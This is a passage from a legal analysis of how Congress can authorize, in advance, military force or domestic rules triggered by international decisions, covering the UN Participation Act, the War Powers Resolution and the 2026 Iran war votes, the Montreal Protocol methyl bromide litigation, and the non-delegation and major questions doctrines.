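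Section 6 defines the force tightly but barely specifies when the Council may use it. The trigger is a Council decision to act, which depends on a finding as broad as a "threat to the peace." Congress would not have known in advance whom the troops would fight or where. But the United States can veto any such decision, and its representative votes as the President instructs, so the Council could never have called up American troops against the President's wishes. Much of the power Congress would have given up under section 6 would have gone to the President, and the rest to a Council that the President could block.

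Senator Burton Wheeler of Montana proposed an amendment that would have required Congress to authorize each use of the forces, but the Senate rejected it by a wide margin. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had already argued that enforcement action on the Council's orders would be international action to keep the peace, not war, and so would not affect Congress's power to declare war. Supporters also pointed out that other countries could not rely on a force that needed a new vote in Congress each time.

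The plan failed for diplomatic reasons. The Council asked its Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff or their representatives, to work out the principles for the agreements. In the committee's 1947 report, its members disagreed on the most important ones. The Soviet Union wanted each permanent member to contribute forces of the same size and composition. The other members preferred comparable contributions, so that one country could supply more aircraft and another more infantry. They also disagreed about where the forces would be based and how soon they had to withdraw after an operation. In 1948 the committee reported that it could make no progress, and no president has ever submitted an Article 43 agreement to Congress. American courts have therefore had no occasion to rule on section 6. Presidents have repeatedly used section 5 of the same Act, which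 covers economic sanctions.

### Korea

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. The Security Council called for a North Korean withdrawal the same day. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Council and so could not veto its resolutions. On 27 June President Harry Truman announced that American air and naval forces would support the South, and that night the Council recommended that UN members help to repel the attack. American ground troops followed within days. Truman consulted congressional leaders but, on the advice of Secretary of State Dean Acheson, never asked Congress to vote on the intervention.

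The State Department defended this decision in a memorandum of 3 July, arguing that the President could use the armed forces as commander in chief to protect American interests abroad. It listed 85 occasions on which presidents had used force without a declaration of war. It also argued that the UN Charter, as a treaty, was part of the law that the President must faithfully execute, and that the United States had a paramount interest in keeping the UN effective.

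Senator Robert Taft of Ohio, a leading Republican, favored helping South Korea and would have voted to authorize it, but he argued that Truman had no legal authority to act alone. Section 6 required an agreement, approved by Congress, that capped the number of American forces serving the Security Council, and no such agreement existed.

Truman's defenders could reply that section 6 did not apply. It deals with forces that a member supplies when the Council orders military action under Article 42, and in June 1950 the Council had only made a recommendation. But this reply undermines the argument that Truman was carrying out a treaty obligation under the Charter, because a recommendation creates no obligation. The timing also weakens that argument, since Truman gave the first orders before the Council recommended any military action.

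The remaining argument was that the President could fight on his own authority. Most of the 85 precedents were small operations, such as landings to protect citizens or chase pirates, whereas the Korean War lasted three years and killed more than 36,000 Americans. Congress funded the war and extended the draft, which supporters treat as approval after the fact. Even so, Taft's legal argument was stronger, because Congress had offered the President a way to obtain standing authority for UN operations, with limits attached, and Truman exercised that authority without accepting the limits.

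### Alliances and the War Powers Resolution

The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 avoided the problem that had led the Senate to reject the League Covenant. Under Article 5, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all. Each member must then help by taking "such action as it deems necessary," which may include armed force. Article 11 requires members to carry out the treaty in accordance with their "constitutional processes."

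This phrase preserves each country's own rules on who decides, without defining them. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee stated in 1949 that the treaty left the division of authority between President and Congress unchanged. A president who believes he may respond to an attack on an ally without Congress can accept Article 11, and so can a senator who believes Congress must vote first. American courts have left the question to the President and Congress, whereas Germany's constitutional court settled the equivalent question for German soldiers.

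A treaty is also a poor basis for advance authorization in the United States because the House of Representatives has no vote on treaties. If a treaty could authorize war, the President and two thirds of the Senate could commit the country to fight without the House's consent.

Congress addressed this concern in the War Powers Resolution, which it passed over President Richard Nixon's veto in 1973. Officials had defended the Vietnam War partly by citing a defense treaty for Southeast Asia. Section 8(a) bars inferring authority to send American forces into hostilities from any treaty, past or future, unless Congress has implemented the treaty with a law that specifically authorizes sending them. The law must also state that it is meant as authorization under the Resolution. Ordinary statutes, including appropriations, must meet the same test.

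Neither NATO's Article 5 nor a Security Council resolution would pass this test by itself. Section 6 of the UN Participation Act would probably fail too, because Congress passed it in 1945 and could not have included a statement that the 1973 law requires. But section 8(a) does not forbid advance authorization. If Congress approved an Article 43 agreement, it could include the required statement in the approving resolution.

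In January 1991, Congress gave a conditional approval tied to an international decision. It authorized President George H. W. Bush to use force against Iraq under a Security Council resolution demanding that Iraq leave Kuwait. Bush first had to tell Congress that diplomacy had failed and would not succeed. But the Council had already acted when Congress voted, and Congress knew whom American soldiers would fight and where.

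Section 8(a) has proved easy to avoid. It prevents presidents from relying on treaties or vague statutes for authority to use force, but it doesn't cover force that a president orders on his own constitutional authority. It is also an ordinary law, which a later Congress can override. In 1999 President Bill Clinton joined NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, which the Security Council had not authorized. The House split 213 to 213 on a resolution supporting the air war, but Congress later funded it. The Justice Department concluded that the funding authorized the war despite section 8(a), because one Congress cannot bind the next.

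### What a Security Council mandate adds

The executive branch now uses its own test for when a president may use force without Congress. As Anderson (2026) explains in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, the executive's lawyers hold that the force must serve sufficiently important national interests and must not be extensive enough to count as a war. They judge whether an operation is a war by its "nature, scope, and duration," and generally reserve the term for long, substantial engagements that expose American troops to significant risk. They concede that the president has this power only where Congress has not specifically restricted it, though they have sometimes suggested exceptions, such as national self-defense.

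The test comes from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department whose opinions bind the rest of the executive branch. *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran*, a commentary in Executive Functions, calls the office's opinions on force "famously promiscuously permissive" and observes that courts have never set limits in this area.

An early case was Haiti, where the Security Council authorized a multinational force in July 1994 to remove the country's military rulers. The Senate then voted 100 to 0 that the Council's resolution did not authorize an American deployment under the Constitution or the War Powers Resolution. Clinton sent about 20,000 troops in September anyway, after the rulers had agreed to leave. The Daily Signal's *Trump Didn't Need Congressional Approval for Iran Strike*, a commentary that favors broad presidential power, cites the Justice Department's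 conclusion that Clinton needed no prior approval. The department's opinion relied on the consent of Haiti's elected president, the low expected risk of fighting, and an appropriations act whose conditions for a deployment Clinton had met by reporting to Congress. It did not treat the Council as a source of authority.

The Council's mandate, which authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, played a larger role in the legal case for the Libyan air campaign of 2011. The Justice Department argued that supporting the Council's credibility was itself an important national interest, and cited Korea as a precedent. It added that a limited air operation without ground troops was not a war. The War Powers Resolution requires the President to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them. When that deadline came, the Obama administration argued that the operation did not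 amount to "hostilities" because American forces faced little danger and mostly supported their allies. In June the House voted 295 to 123 against authorizing the campaign, but on the same day it refused to restrict the campaign's funding.

On this theory, a Security Council finding gives the President a better reason to act without Congress but confers no legal power, and the absence of a finding does not restrain him. A 1989 Justice Department opinion treated the UN Charter as non-self-executing and concluded that it does not limit the President's constitutional authority. The current administration holds the same position, according to Brookings' *Using military force in Iran*.

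### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. President Donald Trump reported the attack to Congress on 2 March, and the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit expired on 1 May, before Congress had authorized any military action. The resolution allows up to 30 more days to withdraw forces safely.

The administration gave several reasons why the deadline did not bind it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that a ceasefire pauses or stops the countdown, according to OPB's *Republicans say they will defer to Trump on Iran war* (2026). A day later, Trump told Congress that the hostilities had "terminated" because the two sides had not exchanged fire since 7 April, CBS News (2026) reported. American forces were still blockading Iranian ports. The State Department's legal adviser had argued that the war continued an existing conflict and was fought in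 self-defense and in defense of Israel, The Jerusalem Post reported. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that the White House also maintained that the War Powers Resolution was unconstitutional.

Several attempts to end the war had failed in both chambers by mid-May, but then a few Republicans changed sides. The table lists the main votes after that, as reported by Anderson and Zengerle, CNBC's *Congress splits on war powers resolutions* (2026) and CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* (2026).

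| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Senate | 50–47 | Moved a joint resolution out of committee |
| 3 June | House | 215–208 | Passed a concurrent resolution directing withdrawal |
| 23 June | Senate | 50–48 | Passed the same concurrent resolution |
| 23 July | House | 214–208 | Passed a further resolution |
| 23 July | Senate | 47–49 | Rejected a joint resolution |
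| 24 September | Senate | 49–50 | Rejected a further resolution |

Congress had twice passed joint resolutions to withdraw forces, which Trump vetoed in his first term, but Anderson notes that it had never before passed a concurrent resolution under the 1973 law. Section 5(c) of that law requires the President to obey such a resolution, which does not go to him for signature. But in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court held that Congress can change legal duties only by passing a measure in both houses and presenting it to the President, who may veto it. Most lawyers believe that section 5(c) is invalid for this reason, although no court has ruled on it. A White House official said that the June vote had no significance and that the resolution ordered Trump to end hostilities that were already over.

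The conflict with Iran resumed on 7 July, after Trump accused Iran of breaking a memorandum of understanding by attacking merchant ships. He sent Congress a new letter dated 10 July. In the administration's view, this opened another 60-day window, according to The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026). If a president can restart the 60-day period after each ceasefire, the limit constrains only wars that continue without a pause.

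Anderson argues that the June resolution still matters legally. The executive's theory of presidential power depends on history, particularly the claim that Congress has long accepted such uses of force. A vote against the war by both chambers is evidence that Congress did not accept this one. The vote might also persuade judges to hear a case they would otherwise avoid, since some courts have said they could act if the President and Congress reached a constitutional impasse. In September, the advocacy group NIAC Action asked a court to declare the war unconstitutional (Hurowitz, 2026, *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War*).

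The war was still going on in late November. By then the Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, but Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, expected them to fall far short of the two thirds needed to override a veto. They would need to attach limits to a bill too important for Trump to veto, and would probably need some Republican votes even for that.

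### Could Congress approve a force in advance?

The case for a section 6 agreement is fairly strong. Congress can authorize force without declaring war, and it can make the authorization depend on a future event. It did so in 1955, when it allowed President Dwight Eisenhower to use American forces to protect Formosa, now Taiwan, and some nearby islands against armed attack. Congress named the territory and the event but left the timing and the size of the force to the President. A section 6 agreement would also limit the size of the force, and both chambers would have approved it.

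The objection is that a decision for war depends on facts that nobody has in advance, such as who the enemy is, what victory requires and whether other countries might join in. If members of Congress vote before these facts are clear, they approve the means of fighting but leave someone else to decide which war to fight. A cap on troop numbers also offers less protection than it seems to, because Congress can hardly refuse to reinforce an approved brigade that gets into trouble in combat.

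The objection is strongest when the trigger is vague. In 1964 Congress authorized President Lyndon Johnson to take all necessary measures against aggression in Southeast Asia, and by 1968 more than half a million American troops were in Vietnam. An authorization that named the force, the region and the kind of attack would probably survive a challenge, especially since courts have tolerated broad delegations in foreign affairs. One that let the Security Council use the same force against any threat to the peace would be more doubtful, even though the United States could veto its use. A court is unlikely to rule on either authorization.

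Speed is a weaker argument for advance authorization than the 1945 debate suggests. Finucane and Bridgeman (2026), in *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, point out that Congress declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor and authorized force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also cite a review of presidents' reports under the War Powers Resolution, which found nearly 40 operations that presidents had described as a response to a threat, a rescue or the protection of Americans. Thirty of these were over within two days, leaving Congress no time to vote, much as the Bundestag had none during the evacuation from Libya.

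Congress would find it harder to withdraw an authorization than to give one. The Bundestag can recall German soldiers by a simple majority, but Congress would have to pass a new law, which a president who wanted to keep fighting could veto. Finucane and Bridgeman complain that this reverses the Constitution's design, because a majority should be needed to start a war, but two thirds are now needed to stop one. They support bills that would automatically cut off money for any nondefensive operation that Congress has not authorized, and would generally allow defensive ones only 20 days. An expiry date would serve the same purpose for an advance authorization, which would lapse unless Congress voted to renew it.

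## The Montreal Protocol and the US rule against delegating lawmaking

American courts rarely rule on whether a president may send troops, but they often rule on whether an official had the legal power to restrict a business, so they have said more about international commitments that limit what companies may produce. The best example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty under which countries phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can tighten the limits at a meeting without negotiating a new treaty, and an American statute requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to adopt the tighter limits. Yet in 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a different kind of decision by the same parties, because doing so might have let an international body make American law.

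### Adjustments and amendments

The countries that negotiated the Protocol knew they would have to revise its limits as the science improved. If every government had to ratify every revision, the changes would take years and some countries would fall behind. Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol* therefore lets the parties make "adjustments." They can change the figure for how destructive a chemical is to ozone and further reduce the production or consumption of a chemical that the treaty already controls. The treaty's secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the parties meet to consider it. The parties must try to reach consensus, but if they fail, two thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Under the rule quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*,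 the decision binds all parties, including those that voted against it, and normally enters into force six months after they receive formal notice.

The parties cannot add a new chemical by adjustment. They must amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. At Copenhagen in 1992 they used both procedures. They used an adjustment to move the end of production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, from 2000 to 1996 in developed countries. According to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the Copenhagen adjustments bound every party from 22 September 1993. The parties also amended the treaty to add the pesticide methyl bromide. A legislature that approves the Protocol thus consents in advance to stricter limits on a known list of chemicals, but it can still refuse to add others.

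In 1990, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to define the Montreal Protocol as including adjustments its parties have adopted and amendments that have entered into force. If the parties speed up a phaseout beyond the Act's own timetable, the EPA must issue rules with a faster schedule, as it did for CFCs in 1993. American companies must obey the EPA's rule, not the adjustment itself, and they can comment on the rule beforehand and challenge it in court.

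Congress was more cautious about methyl bromide. In 1998 it ordered the EPA to end production on a schedule that matched, but was no stricter than, the Protocol's schedule as of 21 October 1998. Because the law named a date, members of Congress could read the terms before they voted, and the EPA's instructions would not automatically change if the parties later tightened the schedule.

### The methyl bromide case

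Farmers inject methyl bromide into the soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. In 1997 the parties adjusted the Protocol to end its production and consumption in developed countries by 2005. They made an exception for "critical uses" because some growers had no good substitute. The parties would decide each year which uses were critical and how much of the chemical those uses needed. They also adopted guidelines that a country should permit new production only after taking all technically and economically feasible steps to reduce use, and only if existing stocks could not meet the need.

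The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) describes how the United States obtained its exemption. The EPA invited applications in May 2002, and its biologists and economists reviewed them. In February 2003 the government asked the parties for about 10,000 metric tons for sixteen uses. Two international expert groups assessed the request, and the parties then deadlocked over exemptions at their November meeting. At a special meeting in March 2004 they agreed that US critical uses came to 8,942 metric tons. They allowed 7,659 tons of new production and consumption, and expected the remaining 1,283 tons to come from stocks.

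The EPA's rule of December 2004 authorized the full 7,659 tons. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that the parties' decisions required the EPA to subtract all available stocks from new production, reserve those stocks for critical uses and check again whether 8,942 tons was the lowest feasible amount. The EPA would not disclose how much methyl bromide the country had in stock, but the evidence suggested at least as much as the entire critical-use allowance for 2005. If NRDC was right, farmers might have needed no new production.

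NRDC first had to show that the rule harmed its members. Its expert predicted that the new production would cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 nonfatal cases of skin cancer. The court had initially dismissed the case because the yearly risk to members seemed trivial. On rehearing, it considered the lifetime risk, which the EPA put at 1 in 129,000 for nonfatal skin cancer and the industry at 1 in 200,000. At those rates, two to four of NRDC's nearly half a million members would be expected to develop cancer because of the rule, which was enough for the court to hear the case.

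NRDC then lost. Judge Raymond Randolph wrote that if courts could enforce the parties' decisions like statutes, Congress must have either delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed other countries and the executive to amend a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. The court didn't decide whether the Constitution forbids either, because judges prefer to read a statute in a way that avoids a serious constitutional question, and it found such a reading. It held that the Act and the Protocol created "an ongoing international political commitment" and gave the parties' annual meetings no power to make American law.

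The Protocol's wording made the court's conclusion easier to reach. The parties had promised only to agree later on critical uses, and nothing in the text suggested that national courts would enforce the conditions they attached. The court compared this to a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel, after which the three countries' representatives met and agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. No one, it said, would think that the agreement had changed American law. The parties' conduct also supported the court's conclusion. When they met after the EPA's rule had taken effect to set exemptions for 2006, they neither criticized the United States nor used the treaty's procedure for dealing with noncompliance.

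*International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation*, an unsigned 2012 note in the Harvard Law Review, criticizes this reading and argues that the texts are unambiguous, since the Act allows exemptions only so far as they are consistent with the Protocol, and the Protocol allows only what the parties decide to permit. That argument is strong for the tonnage, because production of methyl bromide was banned except for the amount the parties approved, so the EPA could have exempted nothing without their decision. It is weaker for the conditions about stocks and feasible alternatives, which the treaty never mentions. The court did not have to say whether a company could lawfully produce more than the approved tonnage, because the EPA had stayed within it.

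The case also left the status of adjustments open, since both sides agreed that the critical-use decisions were not adjustments. Adjustments have a stronger legal basis than those decisions because Congress expressly included them in the Act. Randolph's constitutional worry could still apply to them, because they too change a treaty obligation without a new Senate vote. One answer is that the Senate agreed to the adjustment procedure when it approved the Protocol. Another is that Congress required the EPA to turn adjustments into American rules.

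Judge Harry Edwards agreed with the result but called the holding "precise and limited." The holding did not settle whether American courts must follow an international tribunal's interpretation of a treaty, because the parties to the Protocol had filled gaps in the text rather than interpreting it. The court also stressed that the executive could still carry out the parties' decisions within existing law. After the ruling, the government could keep its promises to the other parties, but private groups could not sue to make it do so.

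### From ozone to the International Court of Justice

Two years later, in *Medellín v. Texas*, the Supreme Court took up the question that Edwards had set aside. The case concerned whether Texas had to follow the International Court of Justice's judgment on consular rights. José Medellín, who was on death row in Texas, lost by six votes to three. The majority relied on the wording of the promise to comply and on the UN Charter's remedy if a country disobeys, which is that the other country may turn to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The majority concluded that the President and the Senate had kept the option of refusing to comply, and that automatic enforcement by American judges would have removed it. Congress never implemented the international court's judgment, and Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

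The Supreme Court objected that no American text clearly gave the international court's judgments domestic effect. It could hardly have objected that the international court had too much discretion, because the judgment concerned one fairly specific treaty provision and a list of named people. McGinnis (2009), in *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation*, argues that the justices demanded more clarity than in earlier treaty cases because this treaty handed a decision to an international body. In his view, Congress or the Senate must say plainly that an international decision will have the force of American law, so that legislators notice what they are giving away. McGinnis explains the President's defeat in the same way. If the President alone could give international decisions domestic effect, the country could acquire new law without the approval of the Senate or Congress.

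### Laws that wait for an event

The D.C. Circuit avoided a constitutional question about the non-delegation doctrine, which courts derive from Article I. Contingent legislation has satisfied the doctrine since 1813, when the Supreme Court upheld the revived restrictions on British trade in a case about the *Brig Aurora*, a ship whose British cargo American officials had seized. The cargo's owner had argued that Congress gave a presidential proclamation the force of law.

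President James Madison had revived the restrictions relying on a French assurance, but France kept seizing American ships. The Court didn't examine whether his finding was right. Defining a trigger as a fact can therefore make it constitutional without preventing it from being activated by mistake.

In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Court broadened what could count as a fact. An 1890 law let sugar, coffee, tea and some other goods into the country free of duty. The President had to end this treatment for any country whose own duties on American products he considered unequal and unreasonable. Deciding whether a foreign duty was unreasonable required judgment, but Congress had already set the rates that would then apply. The Court held that the President was only determining whether the event on which Congress's decision depended had occurred.

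By 1928 Congress had let the President decide the size of tariff changes as well as their timing, under a law that allowed him to raise or lower rates to offset differences between American and foreign production costs. The Supreme Court upheld the law and introduced the intelligible-principle test, which it still uses. Germany has a stricter written rule for ordinances, which requires the statute itself to state the content, purpose and extent of the power it delegates.

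The Court has struck down a statute on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, according to a Harvard Law Review comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Both cases concerned the same New Deal law. *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* was about a section that let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas but gave no guidance on when he should do so. In *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, a Brooklyn poultry business had broken a code of fair competition. The law let the President approve such codes, which industry groups largely wrote, for almost any trade. Since then the Court has upheld statutes that give agencies little more guidance than to act in the public interest or to set just and reasonable rates.

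The Court allowed even broader delegation in foreign affairs in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). Bolivia and Paraguay were at war, and Congress had authorized President Franklin Roosevelt to ban arms sales to them if he found that a ban might contribute to peace. Roosevelt imposed one, and prosecutors charged Curtiss-Wright with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia. The company argued that Congress had left the President to decide whether its conduct would be a crime. The Court upheld the law, reasoning that Congress must often give the President wider discretion in foreign affairs than would be acceptable in domestic affairs.

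The Court granted this latitude because the President has foreign-affairs powers of his own under the Constitution and deals with other governments on the country's behalf, so an international body can't simply claim it. That reasoning supports a statute under which the President acts on an international finding more than one under which the finding takes effect by itself.

### Defining the trigger

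Suppose Congress banned production of a chemical once its concentration in the stratosphere passed a stated level, and named an international panel to measure it. Congress would have chosen the level and the consequence, and a company could go to court over whether the panel had reported a higher figure. The case would resemble the *Brig Aurora*. If the statute instead banned production whenever the panel thought it necessary to protect the ozone layer, the panel would have to weigh cancers against farmers' incomes, among other things. That is policymaking, and judges would have to ask whether Congress may entrust it to people whom no American official appointed or can dismiss.

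The parties' choices about methyl bromide were mostly of the second kind. Applying words such as "critical" and "feasible" requires deciding how much cost growers should bear. American agencies make similar decisions under statutes that are no more precise, but the President supervises the agencies and courts can overturn their decisions.

A numerical trigger still leaves some discretion, because somebody has to select the instruments, decide how many readings are enough and deal with conflicting data. Congress can reduce this discretion by specifying the method in the statute, but it then risks tying the trigger to a measurement that scientists later abandon. Congress could also let an American official reject a finding that was plainly wrong, though this would make the commitment less certain for other countries.

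The Controlled Substances Act of 1970, the main federal drug law, shows how Congress can respond to an international decision that involves some policy judgment. Under a 1961 treaty on narcotics, a United Nations commission can add drugs to the treaty's lists after a recommendation from the World Health Organization. If the treaty then requires the United States to control a drug, the Attorney General must issue an order controlling it, without making the findings or following the procedures that the Act normally requires. The commission in effect decides that the drug will be controlled, and the Attorney General chooses which of the Act's five schedules, each with its own restrictions, best carries out the obligation. The Drug Enforcement Administration, which exercises this power, used it in 2018 to permanently control two synthetic opioids that the commission had listed a year earlier.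 The agency had already imposed its own temporary controls on both.

For mind-altering drugs under a separate 1971 treaty, Congress kept more control. The health secretary first considers whether existing American law meets the new obligation. If it doesn't, the secretary can recommend the ordinary scheduling process or ask the State Department to tell the United Nations that the United States accepts the obligation only in part. If the ordinary process would miss the treaty's deadline, the Attorney General must issue a temporary order, which can place the drug only in one of the two least restrictive schedules. The order lets the United States act on time while it decides what to do permanently.

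A related provision of the drug law lets the Attorney General control a drug temporarily to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety, after considering the pattern of abuse and the risk to public health. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), two people convicted of making a stimulant argued that Congress had delegated the power to create crimes without enough guidance. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the provision. The justices left open whether criminal penalties require more specific guidance, because the provision would have met a stricter test anyway. Congress can therefore let an official ban something quickly in an emergency, as long as the statute describes the hazard and what the official must consider.

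### Is an international body different?

Several legal scholars think courts should examine international delegations more strictly than domestic ones. McGinnis finds that international officials are harder to monitor and control than domestic officials. American voters can remove the President who supervises an agency, but they share control of an international body with other countries, some of them undemocratic. McGinnis would let international decisions bind Americans directly only under a treaty, which needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. The House of Representatives would have no say under this approach, but both chambers vote when a treaty is followed by an implementing statute, as with the Montreal Protocol.

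Other critics would demand clearer language. Curtis Bradley argues for a presumption that decisions of international bodies are non-self-executing, so that Congress would normally have to act before they had domestic effect. Julian Ku proposes that courts enforce such decisions only if Congress has authorized them in exceptionally clear terms. Edward Swaine doubts that the constitutional problem is limited to decisions that courts can enforce, since an obligation that exists only in international law can still change what the United States does. McGinnis answers that many foreign events influence American policy, and that Congress or the President remains responsible for the obligation as long as one of them must bring it into domestic law.

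*International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* takes the other side. It points out that the domestic doctrine is very permissive and that many international bodies have narrower tasks than American agencies. Judges have never found a workable measure of how much discretion is too much, and it is hard to see why they would do better with international bodies. Stricter review could also leave countries unable to solve shared problems. The parties to the Protocol could not agree beforehand on how to phase out methyl bromide, and they might have reached no agreement if they had been required to settle the exemptions first. The note concedes that a few bodies, such as those whose members can amend a treaty by majority vote, may lack sufficient guidance even by the usual standard. Kristina Daugirdas goes further and argues that the non-delegation doctrine is no obstacle to statutes that implement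 international delegations.

Accountability suffers, as critics say, if a foreign decision takes effect with no American official involved. But the problem is much smaller if an official must issue the order, a court can review it and Congress has described the trigger, because voters then know whom to blame. Some critics would forbid such delegations altogether. The others mainly disagree with their opponents about how clearly Congress or the Senate must consent, and by what procedure.

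### The telephone charge case

In 2025 some conservatives hoped that the Supreme Court would use a case about a telecommunications fund to tighten the non-delegation doctrine. The fund subsidizes telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and hospitals. Telecommunications companies pay for it, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets their contributions every quarter as a share of revenue. The challengers objected to the 25.2 percent rate for early 2022, arguing that Congress had given the FCC a power to tax without setting a rate or a maximum.

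The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) upheld the scheme by six votes to three. Congress had told the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" for the fund's programs, which meant no more and no less than the programs needed, and it had described them in some detail. The majority saw little value in a maximum for its own sake, since a law letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would hardly limit the agency. The majority also repeated that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's decision will affect the whole economy than when the matter is narrow and technical. In dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that only elected representatives may decide what taxes the government collects and at what rates.

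A second part of the ruling may matter more for international commitments. A private company estimates the fund's expenses and adds up the revenue figures used to set the rate. The challengers argued that the FCC had handed its power to the company, because it almost always accepted the company's estimates. The majority answered that how often the FCC disagreed was legally irrelevant, and that the company only gave advice because its figures could not take effect without the FCC's approval.

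A statute could use the same arrangement for an international body. The body would find that a trigger had occurred and propose a response. An American official would have to approve the response before it bound anyone, but could do so nearly every time, so the arrangement need not be slow or unreliable. But the FCC appoints the private company's board, approves its budget and can give it instructions, and no American agency would have that control over an international body. A court might conclude that this difference matters less than who makes the final decision, but the Supreme Court has not said so.

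Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but wrote separately about agencies whose leaders the President cannot freely dismiss. He asked whom the public should hold responsible when such an agency makes a bad decision. That question is at least as hard to answer for an international body. Kavanaugh also wrote that the rule against delegating lawmaking has an even smaller role in national security and foreign policy because of the President's powers. An emergency statute would therefore do well to give the final decision to the President or to an official the President can remove.

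### Old statutes and new emergencies

A president facing an emergency might prefer to use an existing statute. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) shows the risk of doing so. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" the importation of foreign property, among other things. Presidents have mostly used it for sanctions. President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country. Within days, the rate on many Chinese goods rose from 34 to 84 and then to 125 percent, on top of an earlier 20 percent.

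The Court held, by six votes to three, that the Act does not authorize tariffs. The Act's long list of powers does not mention duties or taxes, and the government could not name another statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The Court interpreted the Act and did not decide how much tariff power Congress could delegate.

Chief Justice John Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts will not read vague wording as granting a power of vast economic or political importance. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) points out that only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined him on this point. The three justices rejected an exception to the doctrine for emergency statutes, noting that dozens of emergencies declared under the Act were still in force, including the first, from the Iranian hostage crisis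 more than four decades earlier. On the government's reading, a president could have imposed tariffs of any size by declaring an emergency. The government said no court could review that declaration, and Congress would have needed enough votes to override a veto to end the tariffs.

Kavanaugh, with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, would have exempted foreign affairs from the doctrine. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, agreed, noting that early Congresses often delegated power over foreign trade to the President. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The Court is therefore split on whether the doctrine applies to foreign affairs in general. Even Roberts's opinion leaves room for a different result where the President has some constitutional power of his own, because it stressed that the power to impose tariffs in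 peacetime belongs to Congress alone.

Bradley and Goldsmith (2024), in *Foreign Affairs, Nondelegation, and the Major Questions Doctrine*, draw roughly the same line. They oppose a general foreign-affairs exception to the non-delegation doctrine, but would apply the doctrine less strictly where a statute touches on a power the President already holds. They also expect the major questions doctrine to threaten foreign-affairs statutes less than other scholars fear. Under their approach, the President's own powers would probably provide less support for an order stopping American companies from making a product than for a decision about how to vote in an international meeting. The line is also becoming harder to draw. Another Harvard note, *Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft*, describes how recent administrations have cited foreign threats to justify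 restructuring the domestic economy.

*Major Questions About International Agreements*, an article in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review, argues against applying either doctrine to delegations for making or carrying out international agreements. Congress can't dictate the details of an agreement as it can those of a domestic program, because the executive has to negotiate them with other governments. If a court later held that the executive lacked authority, the United States might break its word to countries that had relied on it. These are good reasons for Congress to leave negotiators some freedom over terms, but they are less convincing once the agreement exists, because Congress can then read the text and specify what American officials should do about it.

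The tariff statutes that Roberts contrasted with the 1977 Act offer a model for this. One names the measure it allows, caps it at 15 percent and ends it after 150 days. Others require an investigation and published findings first. If a statute named the treaty, the trigger and the action, and let the order expire after a fixed time, a company would have little reason to argue that Congress never meant to grant the power. The company could still argue that the trigger was too vague, but the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute on that ground since 1935.

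## Security Council sanctions: international orders that reach private parties

The UN Security Council can order every member state to stop trading with a country or to freeze a person's money. Banks, shippers and exporters then have to carry out most of the order within days, because the owner of an account can empty it once the order becomes known. Article 41 of the UN Charter empowers the Council to decide on measures short of armed force, and Article 25 obliges members to carry them out. A bank in London or New York still needs a national rule before it can refuse a customer's withdrawal. The United States and Britain each passed a standing statute for this purpose before the Council had ordered any sanctions. Governments have used both statutes many times, so judges have had to decide how far such advance authorization goes.

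### The statutes of 1945 and 1946

Section 5 of the UN Participation Act lets the President enforce Security Council sanctions in the United States; section 6, on troops, has never been used. Section 5 applies whenever the Council calls on the United States to carry out measures decided under Article 41. The President may then "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" economic relations and communications between a foreign country, or anyone in it, and people or property under American jurisdiction, according to the text in *United Nations Participation Act*, published by OFAC, the Treasury office that runs American sanctions. The President may go only as far as the Council's measures require, and acts by executive order, without a vote in Congress. Willful violation is a crime, and in 2010 Congress raised the maximum penalty to a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison, according to the amendment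 history in Counsel Stack's *Economic and communication sanctions pursuant to United Nations Security Council Resolution*.

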